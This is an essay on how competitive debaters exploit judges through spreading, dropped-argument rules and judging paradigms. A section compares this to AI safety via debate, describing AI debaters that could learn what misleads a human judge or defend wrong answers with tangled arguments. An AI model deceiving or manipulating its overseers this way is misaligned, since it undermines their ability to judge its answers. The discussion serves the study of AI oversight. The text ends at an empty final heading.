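# Competitive debate rules meant to stop debaters exploiting judges

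## How a judged debate works and how a judge can be exploited

In competitive debate, two sides argue for and against a set statement and a judge names the winner. Schools and universities run it much like a sport, with leagues, seasons and national championships. The National Speech & Debate Association, the largest school debate body in the United States, serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, according to its *High School Unified Manual* (2026).

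Debaters advance by winning judges' votes. They are meant to win these votes with good arguments, but for about sixty years they have also used other methods, such as speaking too fast for anyone to answer, using insider jargon, or arguing about the rules instead of the subject. Leagues have responded with new rules and sometimes new kinds of contest. Artificial intelligence researchers now face a similar problem, because some of them hope to check powerful AI systems by having two systems argue in front of a person.

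### One round of policy debate

A debate format is a fixed set of rules covering the sides, speech order, time limits, use of evidence and who judges. Policy debate is the American format in which many of the disputed practices took hold. Two teams of two debate a resolution, a statement that one team must support and the other oppose. High schools across the country debate the same resolution all year. The National Federation of State High School Associations (NFHS, 2026) announced the current one after a 23–8 vote: "The United States federal government should establish national health insurance in the United States."

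The supporting team, the affirmative, proposes a plan, which is one specific way of carrying out the resolution, rather than defending the resolution in the abstract. NFHS's *2026-2027 Policy Debate Novice Case List* (2026) offers beginners several plans. One is Medicare for All, which would build a single government insurer on the existing Medicare programme and eliminate private insurance. The opposing team, the negative, tries to show that the plan would do more harm than good or that a rival proposal would do better.

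The round has eight speeches. In the first four, called constructives, the teams build their arguments. In the last four, called rebuttals, they answer and compare arguments, and by convention judges ignore any that first appear there. The National Debate Tournament (2026), the leading college championship, sets the speech times for college debate in its standing rules, and the National Speech & Debate Association's manual sets them for high school.

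| Speech | College | High school | Typical content in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 9 min | 8 min | The plan, with evidence that it would insure everyone |
| First negative constructive | 9 min | 8 min | Objections: higher taxes, hospital closures, a better rival proposal |
| Second affirmative constructive | 9 min | 8 min | An answer to each objection |
| Second negative constructive | 9 min | 8 min | Some of the objections, in more depth |
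| First negative rebuttal | 6 min | 5 min | The remaining objections |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 6 min | 5 min | Answers to both of the preceding negative speeches |
| Second negative rebuttal | 6 min | 5 min | The one or two objections on which the negative now relies |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 6 min | 5 min | The affirmative's final comparison |

After each constructive, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Some questions clarify what the speaker meant, but most are meant to get an admission that the questioner's side can use later. Each team also has preparation time, ten minutes in college and eight in high school, to use between speeches as it likes. Speeches, cross-examination and preparation take at most 92 minutes in a college round and 80 in a high school one.

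The affirmative speaks first and last, but in the middle of the round the negative gives two speeches in a row, separated only by a cross-examination and totaling fifteen minutes in college debate. A single affirmative speaker then has six minutes to answer both speeches. An argument that takes ten seconds to make and thirty to answer is very useful to the negative at that point, whether or not it is good.

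Judges and debaters take notes on a chart called the flow, which has a column for each speech and a row for each argument, so each answer appears beside the claim it addresses. In the Medicare for All round, one row might begin with "hospitals close at Medicare rates" in the first negative column, followed by "the plan phases rates in" in the next column and then a negative reply that the phase-in is too short. If the affirmative's next column is blank, the affirmative has dropped the argument, and many judges will then treat the claim as true. Much of the evidence on the flow comes from cards, which are quoted passages of published work with a citation and a one-line summary on top.

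At the end of a debate, the judge fills in a ballot. At the National Debate Tournament, the judge must name one side the sole winner, and a coin toss decides a preliminary round if the judge has not decided within two hours and 45 minutes of its official start. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014) also asks for 18 to 30 speaker points and a rank from one to four for each debater, written reasons for the decision, and a tick in a box marked "low-point win" if the team with fewer points has won. The box is there because points reward speaking, while the decision is supposed to reward argument. The decision counts for far more than the points. At the National Debate Tournament, teams with five wins in eight preliminary rounds reach the elimination stage, up to a limit of 32 teams, and speaker points affect seeding only after wins and individual ballots.

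### Assigned sides, and what a win shows

In policy debate, the tournament assigns each team's side beforehand, and every team argues both sides during the event. A pair may therefore defend national health insurance in the morning, attack it after lunch and win both times. Those wins are evidence of the pair's skill, but not of whether national health insurance is a good policy. Even if the affirmative won most rounds of a tournament, that might show only that the affirmative case was easier to argue in the time allowed.

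Theodore Roosevelt thought that assigning debaters a side corrupted them. The Harvard Crimson quotes his complaint that such debating taught a speaker "to talk glibly on the side to which he is assigned", without regard to his convictions. Later defenders replied that students should be committed to open argument as a way for a democracy to make decisions, and that they can keep this commitment whichever side they argue. Either way, half of the debaters in a round are arguing a position that they may think is wrong, and the contest rewards them for making it look right.

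*Judging Debate*, the National Speech & Debate Association's guide for newcomers, asks judges to sit silently and keep their own views of the topic out of the decision. This protects a team from a judge who dislikes its plan. It also means that a judge who knows a figure about hospital closures is false may let it stand if the other side never challenges it.

### What debaters exploit

Judge exploitation means winning a judge's vote through something other than the quality of the argument on the question. Debaters mainly exploit a judge's limited attention, personal rule for deciding the debate, and reaction to style.

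Attention is the most obvious of these. A judge hears each argument once, at the speaker's pace, while writing down the one before. A team can overload the judge, most famously by spreading, which means speaking very fast to make more arguments than the opponents have time to answer. It can also mention an important claim in passing, hoping that the judge and opponents won't think much about it, and then build the last speech on it. The National Debate Tournament's rules now list deliberately reading a quotation unclearly to gain an advantage as an example of misrepresenting evidence.

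Exploiting the decision rule is subtler because it can work even when the judge is attentive, fair and fully aware of what is happening. Most experienced judges have a declared standard for deciding who won, called a judging paradigm, and a team that knows the standard can tailor its arguments to it. One such argument is topicality, the claim that the affirmative's proposal falls outside the resolution. The National Debate Tournament makes topicality a "voting issue", so the affirmative can lose on it however good its plan is. For example, Medicare for All is clearly national health insurance, but if the resolution is to "establish" national health insurance, the negative can still take a few seconds to argue that a country cannot "establish" a programme it already has in part. The affirmative has to answer, since it could lose the round by staying silent. The negative can then drop the point,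 having used up some of the affirmative's speaking time with very little of its own.

Style covers everything in the delivery that makes an argument feel stronger than it is, such as fluency, confidence, length and technical vocabulary. In an experiment with AI-written debates, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that these techniques moved human judges 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). But some leagues deliberately reward delivery, so a speaker who wins on style there has not cheated. The National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate Ballot* (2016), for example, gives style and content 40 per cent each of a speaker's marks.

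So it is not always clear what counts as exploitation, and debaters have argued over this for as long as they have had rules. Topicality arguments also serve a legitimate purpose, because without them an affirmative could choose a plan so remote from the resolution that nobody could prepare for it. Defenders of fast speech say that more arguments test a plan more thoroughly. It seems fairest to treat a practice as exploitation if it would no longer help a debater win when the judge had unlimited time and attention and cared only about the question, though reasonable people will disagree over particular cases.

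The targets also interact, which is one reason a single rule seldom solves the problem. Speaking fast strains the judge's attention, but much of its advantage comes from the decision rule, which counts an argument as true if nobody had time to answer it. The weakness also depends on the judge. A judge with years of practice at the flow is hard to overload but may be quite attached to technical conventions. A lay judge, one without training or experience in debate, does not know those conventions and will probably not tolerate unintelligible speech, but has less to go on besides how convincing the speakers sound.

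### The main formats

Much of the history of debate reform consists of leagues choosing a different judge and then writing a format around that choice. These are the principal ones:

- **Policy debate:** the National Debate Tournament began in 1947; coaches and former debaters judge.
- **CEDA debate:** the Cross Examination Debate Association dates from 1971; its judges too are mostly coaches and former debaters.
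- **Lincoln-Douglas debate:** a one-against-one high school contest over questions of value, national since about 1980; community members judged early on, and former debaters now often do.
- **British Parliamentary debate:** four teams of two, with a world university championship since 1981; experienced debaters judge, in the role of an informed ordinary listener.
- **World Schools debate:** three against three, with an international championship since 1988; trained adjudicators judge.
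- **Public Forum debate:** two against two, founded in 2002; the typical judge, in the words of the National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, is the "non-specialist citizen judge".

### AI debate, and how far the comparison goes

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions that people cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI systems that each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In the paper's example, about where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The Alaska system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali system replies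 that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know any of this beforehand, because each system had a reason to bring up what the other left out. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a system that trains long enough should learn that honesty wins. But the judge decides what counts as a refutation, and if judges keep believing a comfortable falsehood after hearing it answered, training will reward the falsehood.

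There is a mathematical argument for optimism about debate, and it shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose the human judge is replaced by a simple, fast algorithm H that checks statements. With no debaters, H can settle only the questions it can compute for itself, the class P. If one system may offer a supporting argument x, H can settle any question with an answer that is easy to check, the class NP. If a second system may reply with y, the test becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts", and each further turn adds another layer. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players and a number of turns that grows modestly (polynomially) with the size of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. The judge sees only the single path that the debaters choose through the tree of possible arguments, and rules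 on the small point where it ends. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters miss nothing and that the judge is never wrong about that final point, which is a lot to ask of any person.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. It improves the reasoning of a judge who will drop a bias once someone exposes it, but worsens that of a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed. The paper's intuition is that debate therefore works only for judges above some level of ability. Barnes and Christiano found another problem, one college debaters would recognise, when they ran debates between people in 2020. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, the side defending a wrong answer could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest side had no short reply.

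Human debate is a useful precedent here. For decades, clever debaters have searched for weaknesses in judges to win their votes, and governing bodies have tried one remedy after another. The judges usually know less about the year's topic than the debaters do. Irving and colleagues also call debates between humans a useful analogy, and consider legal arguments before a jury especially instructive.

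Irving and colleagues also point to two differences between their game and competitive debate. Their systems choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas a tournament debater must argue the assigned side. A debater in their game can also win by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's case, while a competitive debater is penalized for every argument left unanswered. If judges could be persuaded to follow the single-flaw rule, debaters would gain much less by piling up arguments. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people may find the rule unnatural, because one point can still move a listener after another is shown to be misleading.

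Experimenters have often returned to a format closer to school debate. Liu and colleagues modelled their debates on Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas and gave each AI system a suspect to accuse, whether or not that suspect was guilty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid a system from conceding its assigned statement. The record of competitive debate bears more directly on experiments like these than on the game that Irving and colleagues first described.

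Two limits remain. First, nobody can look up the right answer to a tournament question such as whether the United States should establish national health insurance, so a league can count how often a practice wins but not how often it leads judges to the wrong conclusion. AI researchers can measure this by choosing questions with known answers. Second, human debaters are fallible and short of time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that even its strong debaters made mistakes such as misreading the story under discussion. A college pair might meet a few dozen opponents in a season, while an AI system in training can play as many debates as its developers will pay for, and each one is a chance to learn what misleads the judge. If students found a weakness in a rule within a few seasons, a system trained this way would probably find it too.

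## Speaking fast and the rule that unanswered arguments count as true

Spreading works because speech times are fixed and judges count unanswered arguments as true. A team that wants to say more has to speak faster, and each extra argument is one more that its opponents may drop. Claims that are quick to make and slow to refute work best. In the national health insurance round, a negative speaker can say "hospitals will close at Medicare rates" and read a card on it in half a minute. A proper answer would go into which hospitals, at what rates and over how many years.

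In *Easy Listening* (Sounding Out!, 2012), Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, calls the rule about dropped arguments the "burden of rejoinder". A judge who supplied the missing answer would be debating on one side's behalf, so the rule appeals to judges who try to decide only on what the debaters said (tabula rasa judging). But a judge who follows it treats a point that had no good answer the same as one the opponent ran out of time to answer.

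### The arithmetic of the negative block

This affects the affirmative most after the negative block, the negative's two consecutive speeches. In high school debate, these last eight and five minutes. If the negative makes a new point every 30 seconds, it makes 26 points in those 13 minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer them, or about 11.5 seconds each. At the same pace in college debate, the negative makes 30 points in 15 minutes, and the affirmative then has 12 seconds to answer each.

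At 150 words a minute, an ordinary conversational pace, a speaker can say 29 words in 11.5 seconds, and the point being answered took 75. A 29-word answer on hospitals might be: "The plan phases rates in over ten years, and the hospitals in your study closed in a single year. Your card is about rural hospitals, which the plan exempts." That is a decent reply, but it leaves no room for a card to support it, and the speaker has to give 25 more answers without a pause. At 300 words a minute, the speaker would have 58 words for each answer.

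The negative can speed up too. If each of its points still takes 75 words, doubling its pace doubles the number of points.

| Negative's pace (words a minute) | Affirmative's pace (words a minute) | Points to answer | Seconds for each | Words for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 26 | 11.5 | 29 |
| 150 | 300 | 26 | 11.5 | 58 |
| 300 | 150 | 52 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 300 | 300 | 52 | 5.8 | 29 |

Each team does better by speaking faster, whatever pace its opponents choose. When both speed up, the affirmative again has 29 words for each answer, while the judge has twice as many points to follow in the same time. David Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, called this a "tragedy of the commons" in a 2003 column for debaters. Each debater gains by speaking faster, and no individual judge gains much by discouraging it.

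Real rounds don't follow the table exactly, because many of the negative's points extend earlier ones and the affirmative can answer several at once, which debaters call grouping. Cheshier advises students facing a very fast team to group more than usual and to give their four best answers instead of the fifteen in their files. He also tells them that they aren't losing simply because the other side talks faster, since speed mostly exposes gaps in their preparation. Researchers who looked for a link between speaking rate and tournament success did not find one, perhaps because the debaters they studied were all fast enough already. Still, the result is a reason not to use the arithmetic to predict who wins.

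The negative has another advantage that the table leaves out. It does not need to win 26 points, because its last speech can concentrate on whichever one or two the affirmative handled worst. Cheshier describes teams that open with ten positions, intending to abandon all but the least well answered. The affirmative cannot know which ones the negative will keep, so it has to spread its time over everything, including arguments the negative never cared about.

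The final of the 2012 National Debate Tournament, between Northwestern and Georgetown, shows how much one unanswered argument can matter. The topic was American aid for democracy in the Middle East. According to Eckstein, the negative argued that the affirmative's plan would use up political capital that President Obama needed for a bill on trade with Russia, and that without the bill the United States and Russia would end up in a nuclear war. If the affirmative had failed to answer, a judge applying the rule strictly would have had to weigh the plan against human extinction. The rule could also hurt the negative. If the affirmative replied that Obama had no political capital left to lose, and the negative missed that reply, the negative's whole argument would fail. Such a reply takes about three seconds to say, so both teams learn to make many short answers and to listen for the other side's.

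### How debates got faster

Complaints about fast debaters are older than the term "spreading". *Monthly Archives* (2020), from the competitive debate blog The 3NR, describes a 1918 article in which C. F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota, made many of the criticisms that people make today.

The best series of measurements comes from final rounds of the National Debate Tournament. *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate*, by Bill Southworth, a coach at the University of Redlands, reports that finalists spoke at over 200 words a minute in 1949 and at 318 in 1990. Southworth also tracked the number of quotations. In 1969, when he competed in the tournament, Harvard read 32 quotations in the final and Houston read 30, which he remembers thinking was a lot. In 1973 each finalist read about twice as many. In 1984, when he was one of the judges, the total was 192. Two speeches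 in that round, one by each side, together contained more quotations than the entire 1949 final.

These figures suggest that speed was only part of the change. Between 1949 and 1990 the speaking rate rose by less than 60 per cent, but Southworth says the number of quotations rose sevenfold. Most of the extra quotations must therefore have come from making each one shorter, or from spending more of each speech reading and less explaining. K. R. Colbert's 1981 study in the *Journal of the American Forensic Association* covers finalists' speaking rates from 1968 to 1980 and should show when the rise was steepest, but only its citation is easy to find.

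Some debaters credit or blame the University of Houston for spreading. David Seikel and Mike Miller were a dominant pair there in the late 1960s. The university's *Program History* records a second place at the 1969 national tournament, with Seikel as top speaker, and a third place in 1970, with Miller as top speaker. Eckstein repeats the claim that they invented spreading, but adds that Miller denies it and says the practice began a couple of years before their success. Finalists were already speaking at more than 200 words a minute in 1949, so it seems unlikely that any one team started it, though a successful team may well have persuaded others to copy it.

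Coaches who were there tend to attribute the faster speaking to evidence and topics instead. George Ziegelmueller, in *The National Debate Tournament*, recalls that when he first attended in 1958, most teams carried their evidence in one long file box or a small briefcase. The resolution that year was narrow, about whether employers could require union membership. The amount of evidence grew quickly once the resolutions became broad, and copying machines made it easier to share. The University of Kansas' *KU Debate Hall of Fame* similarly describes debaters in the 1960s packing more into their speeches as more information became available.

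Changes in judging also encouraged fast speaking. In *NDT Debate in the 1970s*, Rosenbaum and Garvin, who won the national title for Harvard that decade, describe two schools of thought among judges. One treated the resolution as a hypothesis to test, and the other treated the round as a choice between competing policies. Under either, a debater who presented more arguments and evidence seemed more likely to win. Teams began to offer several policies at once, and to claim that even a slim chance of global disaster outweighed everything else in the round. A disaster argument takes very little time to make, and opponents can't safely ignore it.

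It is less clear whether debaters are still getting faster. Cheshier thought in 2003 that debate was no faster than twenty years earlier. Eckstein gives a top speed of 400 words a minute, and a former high school debater interviewed for USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Spreading* gives a range of 300 to 400. These figures usually describe the fastest passages, and a single speaker's peak is not comparable with the 318 that Southworth reports for a whole final. Speed may have levelled off in policy debate by the 1980s, near the limit of what trained people can say and write down, but kept rising in the newer formats that leagues had set up to be slower.

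### What listeners take in

Few people outside debate ever listen to speech at 300 words a minute. Bunker (1994), in *Credibility and Argument Strength*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, puts normal conversation at 140 to 180. In the experiments she reviews, listeners lose little or no understanding between 120 and 200. Above that, the results depend on what researchers count as understanding. Some recorded little loss at 282 or even 325 words a minute, but listeners may be able to repeat a message without knowing its facts and implications. Bunker concludes that speech above about 200 words a minute is intelligible but that people do not thoroughly comprehend it. Eckstein puts the threshold for passive listening at around 210. In *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate*, 100 college students who could adjust the speed of a recording chose an average of 207.

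By these measures, the 1990 finalists spoke about 50% faster than an ordinary listener can properly follow. Experienced judges can follow more because they have practised for years, take notes throughout, and know most of the arguments before the round starts. Debaters also help them by varying their pace. The USC debater says that speakers slow down for words they wrote themselves and speed up for quotations, and Eckstein hears the same pattern in the 2012 final, where a slower, deeper voice marked each summary line. A judge can therefore write down the claims at a fairly manageable pace without noting much of the evidence.

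This makes fast debate possible, but the judge hears the evidence least well, even though it is what would let them check whether the claim is justified. Eckstein argues that debaters and judges end up taking the quality of evidence on trust, because nobody has time to assess each source, and that they rank arguments by how much they could affect the result. In his account, a debater may then prefer an obscure argument to a probable one, because opponents are less likely to have an answer ready.

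Under the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo introduced in 1981, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond to the strength of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as how expert the speaker seems. If the model applies to listeners who can't keep up with fast speech, speeding up a message should reduce the penalty for weak arguments.

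Bunker tested this on students whose university was about to move from quarters to semesters. They heard a recorded message in favour of the change, with strong or weak arguments, from a male or female speaker, at 150 or 225 words a minute. She adjusted the recordings to keep the pitch normal. Overall, strong arguments shifted opinions by 2.46 points and weak ones by 1.65, on a scale that went up to 20. Speed made no overall difference to how much listeners changed their minds or how credible they found the speaker.

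With the female speaker, however, the advantage of strong arguments shrank when she spoke faster, which is closer to what the theory predicts. At normal speed, listeners wrote down about two more thoughts in response to the weak message than to the strong one, presumably because they were arguing back. At the faster speed, the difference was only 0.3. They also rated her slightly more credible when she spoke fast. None of this happened with the male speaker, but listeners barely noticed that his recording was faster, so it may not have properly tested the effect of speed.

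I would not put much weight on this experiment for judging debates.

Bunker's participants were students without debate training, and 225 words a minute is much slower than a fast round. Some of the effects appeared only after she dropped ten of the 166 participants, whose opinions had changed by unusual amounts. She cites a 1976 study by Norman Miller and colleagues in which fast speakers seemed more credible and were more persuasive, but also later studies that found no such gain. The evidence seems fairly solid that listeners lose detail above about 200 words a minute. It is plausible that they then judge by the speaker's manner, but there is less support for this.

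An expert judge also has a cue that Bunker's students lacked, which is the blank space on the flow beside each dropped argument. A judge who can't weigh 52 arguments properly can still count the dropped ones, and doing so is quick, looks fair, and is easy to defend to the losing team. The rule may therefore matter most when the judge is under the greatest strain, which is what a debater who is spreading wants.

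### The case for speed

Many former debaters think speed was good for them. Rosenbaum and Garvin, who both went into business, think spreading was a good development on balance. They say that real decisions rarely come down to a few arguments, and that researching many taught them to look at a problem from many directions. They also say that no business situation ever frightened them as much as facing a fast team in the first affirmative rebuttal as freshmen. The USC debater similarly says that spreading moved debate away from public speaking and towards thinking critically about many complicated arguments in a short time.

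The older style had serious faults too. Southworth quotes three leading coaches who named the worst faults of debaters in 1948. One chose insufficient research, another repeated assertion without proof, and the third sweeping conclusions from insufficient evidence. Modern debaters have plainly dealt with the first two. They have done worse on the third, since some argue that a dispute about political capital can end in nuclear war.

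The claim that speed tests a plan more thoroughly is partly right. In the table above, if both teams double their pace, they make twice as many points and still have 29 words for each answer, so the plan faces more objections. But the judge has half as long to think about each one. The extra objections improve the decision only if the judge can still tell the good ones from the bad, and the listening research gives some reason to doubt that.

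Critics also object that spreading shuts people out. The USC debater accepts that only insiders can follow a fast round, and the archive's commentary adds that schools with little money find it harder to train students in this specialised skill. Ben Lerner, a former national finalist, describes in his novel *The Topeka School* (2019) how debaters hold a pen between their teeth to force clearer speech, and read evidence backwards so that understanding the words doesn't slow them down. In a passage that The 3NR reproduces, he compares spreading to the warnings at the end of drug advertisements, which companies also disclose too fast for listeners to take in easily.

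### What the direct remedies did

As the number of arguments grew in the early 1970s, debaters took longer and longer between speeches to prepare their answers. The first formal remedy was a limit on preparation time, which Rosenbaum and Garvin believe the National Debate Tournament introduced in 1973. Such limits have lasted, and they stop teams from stretching out a round, but they do not reduce the number of arguments. Even if a high school team today saved all eight minutes of its preparation time for the first affirmative rebuttal, it would have about 18 seconds to plan each of 26 answers.

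A limit on preparation time also gives teams a reason to use up their opponents' minutes. If a speech is unclear, the opponents have to use some of their preparation time to work out what the speaker said, and Cheshier suggests that debaters complain to the judge about this. The limit probably also encouraged teams to write more of their answers before the tournament. Rosenbaum and Garvin describe these prepared answers, called blocks, becoming more sophisticated and being delivered faster during the decade, though they connect this with broad topics. A debater can read a block aloud much faster than most people can compose a reply, so limiting preparation during the round may make the speeches faster.

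Judges coped by asking for the evidence after the round and reading it. Southworth says that no judge did this when he was debating, up to 1969, and that by 1975 virtually all of them did. He gives a good reason, which is that arguments had come to depend on a lot of evidence that a judge could not absorb by ear. But once debaters knew judges would read the evidence later, they had less reason to make it understandable when they spoke and more reason to present as much of it as possible.

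Some judges in the 1970s tried to reverse this by refusing to read evidence. If they could not understand a card during the speech, they blamed the debater. Refusing reduces the incentive directly, since a card the judge can't follow becomes worthless. But Rosenbaum and Garvin describe the movement as voluntary, and debaters' preferences worked against it. Southworth notes that when teams began ranking judges, they paid attention to which ones read evidence after the round. A judge who refused could promote clear speaking only in the rounds he or she was assigned.

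Debaters now go further and send the text of their speeches to the judge and the other team, who can read along. The USC debater says this appeals because people can read much faster than they can listen. It helps opponents who would otherwise miss a card, and it should make it harder to win just by being unintelligible. But it also removes one of the last practical limits on speed, because the audience no longer needs to catch every word. In 1996, Southworth imagined that teams might one day send their evidence straight to the judge by computer, and asked "who needs to talk?" The documents contain what a team wrote beforehand, which makes up most of the early speeches. They help less in the rebuttals, where a missed answer does the most damage, because debaters may improvise answers there without writing them down.

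According to the 3NR, attempts to restrain speed have largely failed, even in formats that leagues created to be slower. The Big Questions format, which dates from 2016, requires a conversational speed and tone, but someone still has to decide what counts as conversational and penalise a team for exceeding it. Cheshier thought the vast majority of judges would not vote against a team merely for being fast. A numerical cap would be clearer, and researchers who run debates between AI systems can set a word limit, but a human judge can hardly count words while taking notes. A cap also wouldn't fix the imbalance in the block. With both teams at 150 words a minute, the affirmative would still have 29 words to answer each 75-word point, and the negative could still gain by making more, shorter points.

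Cheshier's most interesting suggestion concerns the rule about dropped arguments, not speed itself. He tells debaters to ask the judge to excuse them from answering what nobody could reasonably follow, rather than to vote against a fast team. In his example, a negative speaker in the last rebuttal picks out one unintelligible answer, refuses to respond to it, and tells the judge to vote on it if he or she really wants to reward incomprehensible speech. He thought few judges would dare. The tactic has limits, because the judge may have understood the answer, and a debater who uses it often will get a reputation for claiming that difficult arguments are unintelligible. By 2003 Cheshier had been recommending it for years and had never seen a student try it.

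## How judges decide and who chooses them

A debater who refuses to answer an unintelligible argument, as Cheshier advises, relies on the judge to accept the excuse. Not all judges would, because they have different ideas of what they are deciding when they fill in a ballot. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, coaches turned these ideas into general theories, called judging paradigms, and argued about them in journals. Leagues mostly let each judge pick one. Many tournaments now let teams influence which judges they get, so a team can look for a judge whose paradigm suits it.

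### Five standards and one round

Judges describe themselves in many ways, but most of the descriptions draw on five paradigms.

| Paradigm | What the judge asks |
|---|---|
| Stock issues | Has the affirmative proved every required point: a serious harm, a present system that will not fix it, a plan that would, and a plan that falls within the resolution? |
| Policymaker | Is the plan better than the present system, or than the negative's rival policy? |
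| Hypothesis testing | Has the affirmative overcome the presumption that the resolution is false? |
| Critic of argument | Whose reasoning and evidence were better, in the judge's own assessment? |
| Tabula rasa | Who won by the standards that the debaters themselves argued for? |

Suppose the affirmative in the national health insurance round proposes a single federal insurer that would cover everyone within two years. The negative replies that the states will cover everyone within six years using existing subsidies. Both sides accept these timelines and agree that the two approaches cost the same.

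A stock issues judge votes negative because the affirmative had to show that the present system will not solve the problem, and it conceded that the system will. A policymaker judge votes affirmative because the plan gives people four more years of insurance for the same money. Both judges fully understood the round, and neither let a personal opinion about health care affect the decision.

Rosenbaum and Garvin remember two schools of thought from the 1970s. They associate policymaking with Jim Unger at Georgetown and hypothesis testing with David Zarefsky at Northwestern University. Zarefsky modeled hypothesis testing on science. He wanted judges to doubt the resolution until the evidence overcame their doubt, as a researcher does with a claim.

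Scientists can test a claim in several incompatible ways, however, and debaters took advantage of this. The negative could argue that the states should insure everyone themselves, and also that insuring everyone would ruin the economy. The two arguments are acceptable as separate tests of the resolution, but they make no sense together as a policy. According to *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008), people came to identify the paradigm with the tactics that debaters justified in its name, including contradictory arguments and spreading, and paid less attention to Zarefsky's original reasons for it. He had meant it to make judgment more rigorous, but in competition it helped teams make more arguments.

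### The blank slate

Tabula rasa judges let the debaters choose among these standards. Corbit's 2017 University of Alabama doctoral dissertation, *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment*, describes this approach as the cornerstone for many college judges.

There is a good case for having judges decide only on the arguments made in the round. This stops a judge with strong views on health insurance from punishing a team for its assigned side, and a team can't lose to an objection it had no chance to answer. The National Speech & Debate Association shares some of this concern about bias. Its *Judge Paradigm Guide* (2025) warns judges against publishing specific biases about the topic or the content of arguments, and says that the association may modify or remove statements that don't meet its guidelines.

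The drawback is that a strict blank-slate judge also has to accept false or weak claims that nobody answers. For example, the negative might claim in one sentence that every country with national health insurance has gone bankrupt. Canada has national health insurance and hasn't gone bankrupt, but if the affirmative doesn't answer the claim, the judge has to weigh the plan against national bankruptcy.

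Debaters can also argue over the standard the judge should use. In the invented round above, the affirmative might say "compare the two policies and vote for the better one", and if the negative does not object, the affirmative wins. If the negative says that the affirmative must prove the present system will fail, and the affirmative does not respond, the negative wins. The arguments about health insurance are the same in both cases, so the round is decided by one unanswered sentence about how to judge, which takes very little time to say.

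Few judges seem to follow the paradigm fully. Aaron Marineau of the University of Oregon writes in the tournament site collection *Judge Philosophies* of wanting to avoid using personal opinions and to vote as the debaters direct, but usually declines to vote on procedural complaints unless a team has developed them properly. Mike Baush, a judge in Corbit's study, would read the evidence if the debaters gave no guidance, and dismiss arguments without effective support. Such judges accept an unanswered claim as true only if it meets a minimum standard. The standard protects against the bankruptcy claim, but it also brings back the judge's own opinion, because the judge has to decide what counts as support.

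The by-laws of the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA), as Corbit quotes them, state that debate should be a full and free testing of ideas, but also that some judges, as teachers, feel a duty to discourage practices they consider harmful. CEDA asks judges to balance the two and lets them decide how.

### Debate as a game

Alfred Snider, who coached at the University of Vermont, thought that most of these paradigms were not paradigms at all. *Twenty Years of Gaming* (McGee, 2003) introduces a journal forum in which Snider restated his 1984 theory and four critics replied. Snider defines a paradigm as a whole view of what debate is, and he thinks the accurate view is that debate is a game. He considers policymaking and hypothesis testing only decision rules, which he compares to a game's accounting system. In his view, players can propose a new decision rule and still be playing the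 same game.

Snider's example is an elimination debate between Kansas and Vermont at CEDA's national tournament. The debate followed familiar policy lines until Vermont asked the judge to decide it on the language and framework Kansas had used. Other teams have asked judges to compare performances of poetry or music, or to endorse the team's own political project. Snider welcomed such experiments, but he remarked that a team calling its project a real political act was almost always still trying to win the debate.

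The theory explains why debaters behave as they do under any paradigm, and Snider thought it had spread silently because it described what people already did. He noted that teams never argued about it in rounds because it gave neither side an advantage. Teams do argue about decision rules, because those help one side or the other.

Early critics said debate was too important to be just a game, and Snider replied that perhaps they had never seen the World Cup. Others thought students needed to imagine themselves as legislators to get proper training. In the 2003 forum, David Frank attacked the theory of debate as a game in *The Pedagogy and the Politics of Solipsism*, and Ede Warner analysed the privilege involved in treating debate as a simulation. Woods (2003) argued in *Changing the Game?* that the conflict is about what a judge should weigh. Since no government acts on a judge's ballot,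 some teams say the judge should assess the debaters' own words and conduct instead of imaginary war deaths. Their opponents think this leaves the judge with nothing to weigh. Each side can use its own standard to dismiss the other's evidence, so more evidence will not settle the dispute.

A harder problem for Snider is that a game offers no obvious grounds for complaining that someone won badly. If every decision rule is a legitimate move, then talking a judge into a convenient one is good play. *Adaptation to Adjudication Styles in Debates and Debate Education* (2010) classes his theory under "trophy seeking" debate for roughly this reason. Snider answered that people can redesign a game, and he thought formats should balance research, persuasion and strategy according to what the participants need. That is sensible, but it shifts responsibility from the players to whoever writes the rules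 and picks the referees.

### Telling debaters what the judge wants

If judges differ this much, it seems fair to tell debaters in advance what each judge prefers. For its 2000 national championship, CEDA required every judge to submit a typed page, the *Judging Philosophy Statement*, describing their role and paradigm. The University Interscholastic League (UIL), which runs school contests in Texas, has printed a *Judge Philosophy Booklet* (2023) for its state tournament and tells debaters to keep it and bring it every day. In it, judges say whether they value communication above resolving the issues, and whether they prefer quantity or quality of evidence. On UIL judge cards, they also rate particular arguments from 1 to 5, including topicality and the kritik, an argument that attacks the assumptions or language behind the other side's case.

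These statements reduce the advantage of teams whose coaches already know the judges, but they also tell teams which arguments a judge will reward, sometimes with a number attached. Abolishing them would probably not help much, because well-connected teams would get the same information through gossip and other teams would go without it.

### Letting the teams choose

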